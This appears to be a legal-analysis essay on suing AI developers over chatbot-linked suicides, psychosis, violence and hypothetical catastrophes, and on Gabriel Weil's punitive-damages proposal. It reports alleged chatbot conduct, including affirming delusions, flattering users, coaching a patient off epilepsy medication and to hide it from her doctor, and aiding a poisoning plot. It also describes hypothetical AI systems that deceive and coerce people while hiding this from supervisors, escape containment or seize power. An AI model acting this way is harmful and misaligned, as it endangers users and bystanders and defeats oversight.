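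The same statistics help OpenAI on causation. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A death that follows many conversations is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed, and families need the content of the conversations to show that its replies did.

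Plaintiffs also face an old rule that suicide is a voluntary act that breaks the legal chain of causation. A California appeals court relaxed the rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), holding that a negligent defendant can be liable if it caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to kill himself. This helps explain why so many complaints describe dependency and delusion building up over months. OpenAI could more easily defend a case about a single dangerous answer to someone who had already decided to die.

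California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It will probably make little difference in *Raine*, because OpenAI blames the user, and the statute still lets companies dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. A court might also decline to apply it to deaths before 2026. The statute could be more useful to a plaintiff hacked by an escaped AI agent, because the developer would be tempted to argue that the agent acted on its own.

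### The coordinated cases over GPT-4o

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of four families whose relatives had died and three users who had survived. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. His parents claim that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

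The same lawyers asked for a single judge to handle the seven suits together with *Raine*. They argued that all eight cases challenge the same design features, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and excessive agreement with the user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' count of five deaths across the eight cases, at ages from 16 to 48.

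Judge Stephen Murphy granted the coordination request on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and added four newer suits, bringing the total to 12. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine opposed it, as did the bank acting for the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself. Murphy's order doesn't give their reasons. It halted every case until a coordinating judge took over, and barred new motions about discovery or the adequacy of the complaints in the meantime.

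Under coordination, each family keeps its own claim, while the judge decides shared questions once and can pick a few cases to try first. If that judge held that GPT-4o was a product, the ruling would apply across the group, and an appeal could give California its first binding precedent on chatbots. Murphy's order establishes only that the cases are complex and similar enough to manage together.

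Plaintiffs kept filing during 2026:

- In June a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.
- In July Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued over a delusion that ended in a suicide attempt. He had repeatedly told ChatGPT about his medication, and he alleges that it agreed he was Jesus Christ. He wants a judge to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026).
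- In October the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued over advice that she allegedly followed in giving up her medication.
- On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits by the parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, and by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and that they are now recovering.

These suits bring the total to at least 19, counting the 12 coordinated cases and a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice. The true number is probably higher, because reporters don't cover every filing, though some plaintiffs may also have dropped their cases. In a related federal suit, Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April to dismiss a claim by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT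 provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He ruled only that the claim could run alongside the state case brought for the mother's estate.

Product liability may help survivors who allege purely psychological harm less than it helps bereaved families. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed a gambling-addiction suit against DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury for a product claim, as Mondaq notes. Lines overdosed, which is a physical injury. Hill and Works would have to show that they were also physically hurt or that California law is less strict.

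The *Habib* case could have the widest effect. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy began asking ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy in January 2026, and that over three months the conversations moved towards nihilism. His parents allege that on 30 March he asked directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the consumer app in February, so the later conversations presumably involved a newer model. If so, the company can't defend this suit by saying it has already retired the product.

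His parents want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. Frontier safety advocates similarly want an outside check for dangerous capabilities before a model is released. A judge who restricted children's access would be responding to a documented death, and the order would cover only a defined group of users. An order to withhold a model from everyone would need much stronger justification.

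### Using the Model Spec to prove a safer design

The Wan family's complaint contains the clearest attempt so far to prove that OpenAI could have built a safer product. Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old Amazon engineer who had had epilepsy since age 14. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the family's allegation that GPT-4o wrote her a day-by-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days. The family also alleges that it advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed her falling drug levels. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

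Her parents' lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. It ranks rules by authority. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice ranks lower. The lawyers argue that OpenAI should have set an equally firm limit on medication advice, and that the defendants "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

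This is a clever way to show feasibility, because the evidence comes from OpenAI and the alternative is already in use. The family doesn't have to invent a new kind of model and persuade a jury that it would work. OpenAI could respond in several ways, though.

Rules in the Model Spec are goals for training, and models sometimes break them, so the family would need test results showing that firm rules change a model's behaviour more than weaker guidance does. It is also easier for a company to compare a reply with existing books and lyrics than to tell a dangerous plan from a question by a nurse, or by a patient whose doctor has told her to cut down.

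OpenAI will also argue that a firm limit would block legitimate questions. It says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If the limit wrongly blocked 1% of them, more than 3 million people a week would lose an answer, including some who have no doctor to ask. The family would therefore do better to propose a narrower design, in which ChatGPT explains how doctors lower the dose of a drug but refuses to write a personal schedule for stopping it or to advise hiding the plan from a doctor. This design would preserve most of the benefit and still cover the conduct the family alleges.

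They must also show that the limit would probably have saved her. OpenAI can argue that she wanted to stop taking the drug and might have done so anyway. Some people with epilepsy die suddenly while taking their medication, so doctors will have to testify about whether her low drug level caused her death. The complaint puts that level at one-fifth of the therapeutic minimum, and her neurologist told *The New York Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. If a California jury accepts that the design caused her death, OpenAI will have to justify the design. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint when the case was reported.

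A plaintiff could use the same method against a developer that handles dangerous abilities inconsistently. Suppose a company filters one model's answers about chemical weapons and then sells a second model without the filter. A victim of an attack planned with the second model could point to the first as proof that a safer design was feasible. But product liability normally covers only products that a company has put on the market, so victims of an agent that escapes during internal testing would have to rely on negligence or on laws against hacking.

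Another risk is that companies will respond by publishing less. OpenAI published the Model Spec voluntarily, and its lawyers may now prefer a vaguer one. For catastrophic risks, SB 53 limits how much companies can withhold, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework even if it helps plaintiffs.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI have made several changes of the kind the families wanted, but some of them came before the lawsuits.

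| Change | Date | Relation to the suits |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's app stops being rated suitable for 12-year-olds | August 2024 | Two months before Garcia sued |
| OpenAI reverses an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering | Spring 2025 | Months before the Raines sued |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | September 2025 | A month after the Raines sued |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | A year after Garcia sued |
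| OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to apply teenage safeguards | January 2026 | Five months after the Raines sued |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from the consumer app | February 2026 | Days after the coordination order |

The strongest evidence that a suit caused a change concerns OpenAI's parental controls, which can now alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. OpenAI announced them within days of the *Raine* complaint, and they addressed one of its main criticisms. The company also set up an expert council on safeguards after Adam's death, according to Hindustan Times. But the complaint coincided with heavy press coverage, and within weeks the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and the Senate had held a hearing at which Matthew Raine testified. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the lawsuit, the coverage, the inquiry or the hearing mattered most. The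 lawsuit probably contributed to the other three, since it brought the family's chat logs to the attention of reporters and politicians.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons for restricting teenagers. Garcia's suit had generated many of those reports, so it may have contributed indirectly to the restriction, even if the company never changed anything on a lawyer's advice.

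The withdrawal of GPT-4o is weak evidence that litigation can influence developers, despite its timing. OpenAI had already tried to retire the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, before the Raines sued, but restored it for paying customers after complaints. By early 2026, few people still used it. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI more eager to retire the model, but it also had ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

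Discovery could give a better answer, because internal messages may show why OpenAI made each change and how long it had known it could make it. The families could also use the changes in court. California normally keeps later safety improvements out of evidence in negligence cases, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, reasoning that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous just to avoid helping one plaintiff. If the coordinating judge rules that ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could show the jury the parental controls that OpenAI introduced five months after Adam died, and ask why it hadn't offered them sooner.

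## Claims by people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot

A murder victim's family has one advantage over the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, because OpenAI can't blame the murder victim for misusing ChatGPT if she never used it. But the killer used it and then chose to commit a crime, and courts are reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime. Victims' families would face the same difficulty if someone used a model to plan an attack that killed thousands.

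### What a company owes to strangers

Product liability has protected bystanders in California since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), when the state's Supreme Court let people in an oncoming car sue the maker of a defective car that had swerved into them. The court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can inspect what they buy. So if a judge treats ChatGPT as a product, a victim who never used it can still claim that its design was defective.

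A negligence claim requires a duty of care. In *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), an officer had made a speeding driver stop on the central strip of a highway, where a truck hit the car. The court held that the officer owed the passengers a duty because he had exposed them to a third person's foreseeable bad driving. But people usually have no duty to protect strangers from a danger they did not create. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the same court held that the US Olympic Committee had no duty to protect athletes from a coach who abused them, because it had no special relationship, like that between a school and its pupils, with either the athletes or the coach.

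Victims will therefore argue that OpenAI gave a dangerous person a tool that helped him plan. They will compare this to the officer putting the passengers in the truck's path. OpenAI will argue that it merely failed to notice what a user intended. That argument is weaker if ChatGPT improved the user's plan than if the user only mentioned it.

Even where a duty exists, an unforeseeable crime can be a superseding cause, meaning that it breaks the chain of causation. But a crime doesn't break the chain if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the key to your flat can still be liable if the stranger steals your television.

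*Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004) shows how strict judges can be about foreseeability. A man deliberately drove through the fence of a day-care playground and killed two children. Their parents argued that the fence was too weak for a playground beside a busy road. The California Supreme Court ruled against them because nobody had committed a similar crime there before, even though an accidental crash was foreseeable.

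### When someone must warn a victim

The main exception for dangerous third parties comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

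The duty has limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a teenage offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. California later passed a law limiting therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable person.

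OpenAI receives its users' confidences and can search them and cut off their access, but it isn't a therapist and has no personal relationship with most of them. The best argument for extending *Tarasoff* is that a company whose staff have read a threat against a named woman knows as much as the psychologist in that case did. The argument is weaker if no one at the company has read the threat.

Scale is the main reason for caution. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is seriously planning to attack someone. An automated filter that catches 90% of those 900 people, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, would flag 810 planners and about 90,000 innocent users. Less than 1% of the people flagged would be planning an attack. Requiring OpenAI to report them all would overwhelm the police and frighten many innocent people, such as novelists. But if a trained reviewer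 spent ten minutes on each flag, the work would take fewer than 400 full-time staff, which OpenAI could afford. A duty to review flags and act on credible threats is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to report every flag.

### What OpenAI allegedly knew before each attack

The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old from Greenwich, Connecticut, have sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in August 2025. According to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that she was monitoring him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The conversations he posted online contain no discussion of killing her, and her estate says OpenAI has refused to provide the rest.

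The heirs mainly allege that OpenAI knew its model was unsafe, not that it knew Adams was in danger. They claim that Sam Altman personally overrode safety objections to rush its release. This could support a design claim, but it wouldn't establish a *Tarasoff* duty unless the missing conversations contain a threat. The federal ruling that lets her son's estate sue separately doesn't settle what OpenAI owed Adams.

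Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. She sued OpenAI in federal court the following May. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman on where and when he would find the most victims and which gun and ammunition to use. Joshi claims that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat, according to Hindustan Times. Her claim implies that OpenAI should have known about the plan, which is harder to prove than actual knowledge. Florida's attorney general has also sued over the shooting.

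OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has also answered a free-speech defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Press coverage up to the start of December 2026 reports no ruling on the motion.

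Her best precedent on speech may be *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has not conceded this, and describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately.

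Families who have sued over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger evidence that OpenAI had notice. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company flagged the alleged shooter's account in 2025 but did not tell the police. If that is right, the question becomes whether OpenAI responded reasonably, rather than whether it could have spotted the danger. OpenAI could still argue that the conversations identified no victim or showed no imminent threat, and the families would need to show that a call to the police would probably have prevented the attack.

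In November 2026 James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his estranged wife's alleged attempt to poison him. He says he was violently ill for about 72 hours in July 2025 and later found a note in her handwriting that listed substances and included the words "clear all convos." He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her suspicions and gave her doses calculated for his weight, according to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* (2026). OpenAI says it banned her and gave police information. Neither the press accounts of his complaint nor OpenAI's statement mentions an internal flag before he fell ill.

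Gates first has to prove that his wife poisoned him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reported that prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. He can still win because a civil suit requires only a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard than in a criminal trial.

Gates's case is also harder because, by his account, his wife told ChatGPT that she feared he might poison her. OpenAI can argue that a frightened wife deserves an answer about a toxic plant. Gates can reply that the conversation moved on to whether the poison would show up in an autopsy, and that ChatGPT told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason." Each question has an innocent explanation, so a good safeguard would have to judge the whole sequence.

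### Jane Doe v. OpenAI

A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe makes the most detailed allegations about what OpenAI knew. Her law firm, Edelson PC, filed her *Complaint* (2026) on 9 April, and a judge granted her an order within four days. She says that after months of using GPT-4o, her former boyfriend came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT rated him "a level 10 in sanity" and wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports portraying her as abusive, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

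On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed the alleged stalker's account for activity in a category it called "Mass Casualty Weapons." He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day after what it described as a careful review. The next day it restored his access and apologised. In November Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. A support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling," but she says she heard nothing more.

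His messages then became threatening. In January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Less than two weeks later police arrested him on felony charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April a judge ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person you know is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The claim suits her facts because OpenAI had taken away the user's access to ChatGPT and then restored it. It also depends less on what ChatGPT wrote than a design claim does, and more on OpenAI's decision to restore his account.

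Doe can't show what triggered the flag, because she hasn't seen most of the stalker's conversations and relies largely on emails and reports that he sent her. One chat title that her lawyers treat as sinister, "Fetal suffocation calculation," may refer to his medical theories, since his list of papers included one on fetal asphyxiation from mothers' sleep apnea. The filter could have wrongly flagged such writing as a plan to kill people. In that case, the reviewer may have been right about weapons and still missed the danger to Doe. Her November letter to OpenAI is better evidence than the flag, because it identified both the stalker and his target.

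Causation will also be difficult to prove. A lawyer outside the case told Daily Journal (2026) that the causal link was "very attenuated." The man might have stalked Doe without a chatbot, but he could hardly have produced so many official-looking reports about her so quickly.

For the emergency hearing on 13 April, her lawyers asked for five things in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026):

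- cut off the man's access to ChatGPT and other OpenAI products
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell Doe if he tried to return
- warn other potential victims and the police of any threat in his chats
- preserve his full chat logs and give them to Doe

They pointed out that OpenAI had already promised the Canadian government after Tumbler Ridge that it would strengthen its referrals to the police. They also relied on California's sliding scale for such orders, which lets a plaintiff obtain one with a less certain case if the plaintiff faces much greater harm than the defendant.

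Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Coverage of the order doesn't mention her requests about warnings. OpenAI had already suspended the account (on 8 April, it says), so the lock mainly stopped it from reversing that decision again. Getting the logs may have mattered more to her, because plaintiffs normally wait months for such evidence.

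OpenAI raised the user's First Amendment rights, but the judge apparently did not discuss them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. OpenAI is free to ban a customer, but a court order barring someone from a tool for writing and research is a government restriction on speech. This objection could matter more for a permanent ban than for a three-week lock.

News reports don't cover the May hearing, so it is unclear whether Kahn extended the order or the parties reached an agreement. His April order doesn't establish that OpenAI owed Doe a duty or breached it.

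Still, the court acted on Doe's fear of an attack before one happened, while Tamlyn Hunt could not persuade a federal judge in Hawaii to act on the risk he feared. Doe could name the man she feared, show his threats and identify the account he would use. OpenAI lost one customer by suspending that account. Hunt wanted OpenAI's products out of a whole state and could not point to anyone who threatened him. On a sliding scale, a plaintiff who fears a general catastrophe can claim a much larger harm than Doe could, but has less evidence that the harm is coming and wants an order that would burden the company far more.

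Doe's longer-term demands are closer to Hunt's. According to The Decoder, she wants a court to stop ChatGPT from offering therapy or from writing psychological diagnoses of identifiable people. Those changes would affect millions of users who aren't threatening anyone, so the April order is weak evidence that she will get them.

### A biological attack planned with a model

Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses a commercial AI model to solve problems in making a pathogen. He releases it and kills 200 people. Months before the release, the developer's filter had flagged him and a reviewer had restored his account. One victim's daughter sues the developer for negligence.

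The internal flag would help her most. The category "Mass Casualty Weapons" is a poor match for the stalking in Doe's case, but here it would describe the crime that followed. The category's existence also shows that OpenAI foresaw this kind of misuse. Doe's lawyers argue that it suggests such content is widespread on ChatGPT, but that doesn't follow, because a company can create a category for content it has never seen.

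The daughter could also use the developer's own tests and published safety framework as evidence. If the tests showed that the model could help a novice get past steps that normally require an expert, the developer could hardly call the attack unimaginable. If the developer promised certain safeguards for models above a stated level of capability, then released such a model without them, it would have trouble arguing that its precautions were reasonable.

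The developer would cite two failed lawsuits over fertiliser bombs. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a maker of ammonium nitrate, but in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) a federal appeals court held that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause. The court reasoned that few people could obtain the ingredients for such a bomb, mix them correctly and set it off. Another appeals court reached a similar result the next year in a lawsuit over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

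That reasoning would work against an AI developer whose model makes scarce expertise widely available. The fertiliser maker also didn't know the bombers, whereas the developer had flagged this customer. Without a flag, the developer would have a much stronger defence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable under a federal anti-terrorism law for an Islamic State attack, partly because they had treated the group's supporters like any other users.

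Under *Wiener*, the daughter's claim would be weaker because no similar attack had happened before, but it would not necessarily fail. In 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue airlines and Boeing even though terrorists had not previously flown airliners into buildings. He reasoned that hijackers might foreseeably crash a plane and kill people on the ground. The daughter could likewise argue that the general danger was foreseeable even if nobody had predicted this attack.

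*Tarasoff* would help her less, because the attacker named no victim and the developer had no specific person to warn. Negligent entrustment doesn't require an identifiable victim. Someone who lends a car to a drunk driver, for example, can be liable to any pedestrian the driver hits. But the daughter would have to persuade a court to extend that doctrine from physical objects to an online account.

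The plaintiff would struggle most to prove that the model's help mattered. Much of the relevant science is in journals and textbooks, and the attacker could have asked a rival's model. If he had a 2% chance of succeeding without the model and a 3% chance with it, only a third of successful attacks would be due to its help, which is below the more-likely-than-not standard. If the model raised his chance from 1% to 3%, the share would be two-thirds, and she could meet the standard. As a rule of thumb, the model must have more than doubled the chance of success. Nobody can measure such chances precisely, so she would do better with chat logs in which he describes being stuck and then succeeds by following the model's advice.

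Other people would also have contributed to the deaths. A company might have sold the attacker genetic material without checking the order, and a laboratory might have let him use its equipment. If their carelessness was foreseeable, it wouldn't automatically excuse the developer, but a jury could assign them part of the blame and reduce the developer's share.

If the daughter could win, developers would have reason to improve how they review flagged accounts, when they restore them and whom they tell. The larger the likely damages, the stronger that reason would be. Someone seeking a court order before an attack would need evidence closer to Doe's, such as a specific threat from a known user. Developers hold most of that evidence, and a careful terrorist is unlikely to send any of it to his intended victims.

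## Damages as a deterrent to catastrophes no one could pay for

The threat of damages deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. A company with $500 billion would lose the same $500 billion whether its model killed 100,000 people or 100 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for risks beyond that point. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for having risked the catastrophe as well as for the harm done.

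### Weil's argument

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer keeps the profit from a powerful model, while strangers bear much of the risk. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would want to take every worthwhile precaution. Nobody in government would need to know which precautions work, because the developer would have a reason to find out. His argument then runs as follows:

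1. A company ignores the part of a possible loss that it could not pay.
2. The worst AI catastrophes would cost far more than a developer and its insurers could pay.
3. Some smaller accidents have the same causes as those catastrophes and happen more often.
4. A court can therefore correct the company's incentives by adding the unpayable part of the risk to the damages for those smaller accidents.

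Executives also care about their reputations and their own lives, so they wouldn't completely ignore damages their company couldn't pay. But in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil pointed out that the end of the world is much less bad for one company than for everyone else combined. He also estimated that liability insurance policies covered at most around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators commonly use. After a large enough disaster, there might also be no working court in which to sue.

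Courts normally use punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, but Weil wants to use them to put a price on risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would collect an equal share of that $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

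### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer can pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability is $50 million. That leaves $950 million of expected harm that the developer has no financial reason to prevent.

Now suppose that one release in 100 causes a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. To make the developer expect to pay the missing $950 million, a court would have to charge this much for each accident:

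$950 million ÷ (1/100) = $95 billion

The charge would change how much the developer is willing to spend on safeguards. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the chance of the disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under ordinary damages, it would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would leave it out. With the extra charge, it would save the developer the full $500 million, because the charge falls along with the risk.

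Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. The formula's last two terms measure how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average injury. If the smaller accident in the worked example causes $100 million of harm, C_T is $1 million, because the accident happens once in 100 releases. With average relatedness, the formula again gives $95 billion.

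The clinical trial example doesn't follow this formula. The developer pays $2 billion for a $2 billion risk, which is enough only if the accident was certain to happen. If only one such system in 100 caused an accident, the developer would expect to pay $20 million. Weil also suggests that juries could estimate C_T from the harm the system actually did, which would repeat the mistake. A legislature that adopted his idea would have to fix this.

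The scheme also works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. The worked example has 100 for each catastrophe. With only ten, the charge would be $950 billion, which the developer couldn't pay, so the original problem would return. Weil accepts this limit, writing in *Your AI Breaks It?* that ten warning shots per catastrophe probably wouldn't be enough to deter the most extreme risks.

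Nobody can measure a 1-in-10,000 risk directly, and experts disagree by much more than a factor of ten. The charge would be $950 billion if the jury believed a witness who put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and $950 million if it believed one who put it at 1 in a million. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk to tell whether a rule is worth its cost, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. He adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't lean in one direction. But a developer couldn't pay an award that was far too high, so the errors wouldn't cancel out and the average payment would be too low.

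### Whether a chatbot suicide is a near miss

Weil uses elasticity to measure how closely an accident is related to a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected harm from the accident also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

By this measure, most of the chatbot death suits are only weakly related to loss of control. Age checks and alerts to parents might save a suicidal teenager, but they would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment. The connection is closer if the Raines are right that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into about a week, because a company that gave its testers more time would probably catch more problems of both kinds.

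Even a weak link between the harm in a case and the risk of catastrophe would produce very large awards. Suppose that halving the harm from chatbot suicides would reduce the risk of loss of control by 1%, an elasticity of 0.02, and that the average elasticity for all accidents is 0.5. A suicide case would then carry 4% of the normal charge. In the worked example, that is $3.8 billion on top of $100 million in compensatory damages. A jury would have little basis for choosing 0.02 over zero, even though the choice would change the award by $3.8 billion.

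The Hugging Face hack is much closer to what Weil has in mind. Better containment would have prevented it and would also make a worse escape less likely.

The most dangerous systems might give no such warning. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that some systems will have narrow goals and won't mind being caught, and that others will try to seize power and fail. He said he doesn't know how often this will happen, and that other policies would be needed for dangers that come without near misses.

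### Which risks a company would work on

Ordinary damages encourage developers to focus safety spending on the most frequent claims. Suppose a developer releases one model a year like the one in the worked example and also expects to pay $10 million in each of 50 suicide cases a year. Those cases would cost it $500 million a year, ten times its expected liability for the disaster. A manager who wanted to reduce the company's legal costs would assign the safety staff to suicide prevention, even though the expected harm from the disaster is twice as large. Some of that work might also reduce other dangers, but there is no reason to expect that much of it would.

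Weil's formula is supposed to correct this. A developer that reduced small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk would pay less in compensatory damages but the same in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges one exception. A developer that eliminated small accidents entirely would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its model remained. It might do this by training the model to avoid visible misbehaviour, which could also remove the warnings that its own researchers need.

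A potential charge of $95 billion would also give a developer a strong reason to conceal an accident or settle quickly. A victim with $100 million in losses might accept $2 billion rather than wait years for an uncertain verdict, and the developer would then pay about 2% of the intended charge. Weil has suggested that plaintiffs should perhaps not keep all the punitive damages. That would avoid a windfall but make early settlement even more attractive, because the two sides could share money that would otherwise go to someone else. Lawmakers would need to require developers to report near misses, and might also need to let a public official object to settlements.

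### The limits on punitive damages

State law normally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance of the evidence. A developer that seriously underestimated a risk may have been careless without being reckless. A plaintiff would have a better case if the company had kept running a system after learning that it had escaped.

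Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop this requirement. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes liability, whether or not it acted maliciously. Weil told AXRP that courts hadn't followed their advice and probably wouldn't follow his.

The Constitution also limits the amount of punitive damages. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal crash in Utah. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle with the victims for his $50,000 policy limit and assured him that his assets were safe. A jury then found him liable for $185,849. State Farm eventually paid it all, but Campbell and his wife sued the company for bad faith and fraud. The Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensatory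 damages and $145 million in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated due process. Justice Anthony Kennedy declined to set a fixed limit, but wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. He added that the limit may be as low as one to one when compensatory damages are substantial. In the worked example, the ratio is 950 to one.

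| Rule in the worked example | Punitive damages per accident | Total expected liability per release |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages only | None | $51 million |
| Punitive damages at 1 to 1 | $100 million | $52 million |
| Punitive damages at 9 to 1 | $900 million | $60 million |
| Weil's charge | $95 billion | $1.001 billion |

Punitive damages at nine to one would close less than 1% of the gap that Weil wants to close.

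Kennedy also rejected reasoning very similar to Weil's. The Utah Supreme Court had justified the large award partly by saying that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Kennedy wrote that this "had little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells." He said courts could allow higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect or when an especially bad act causes little economic loss, but neither exception obviously covers an accident that costs $100 million.

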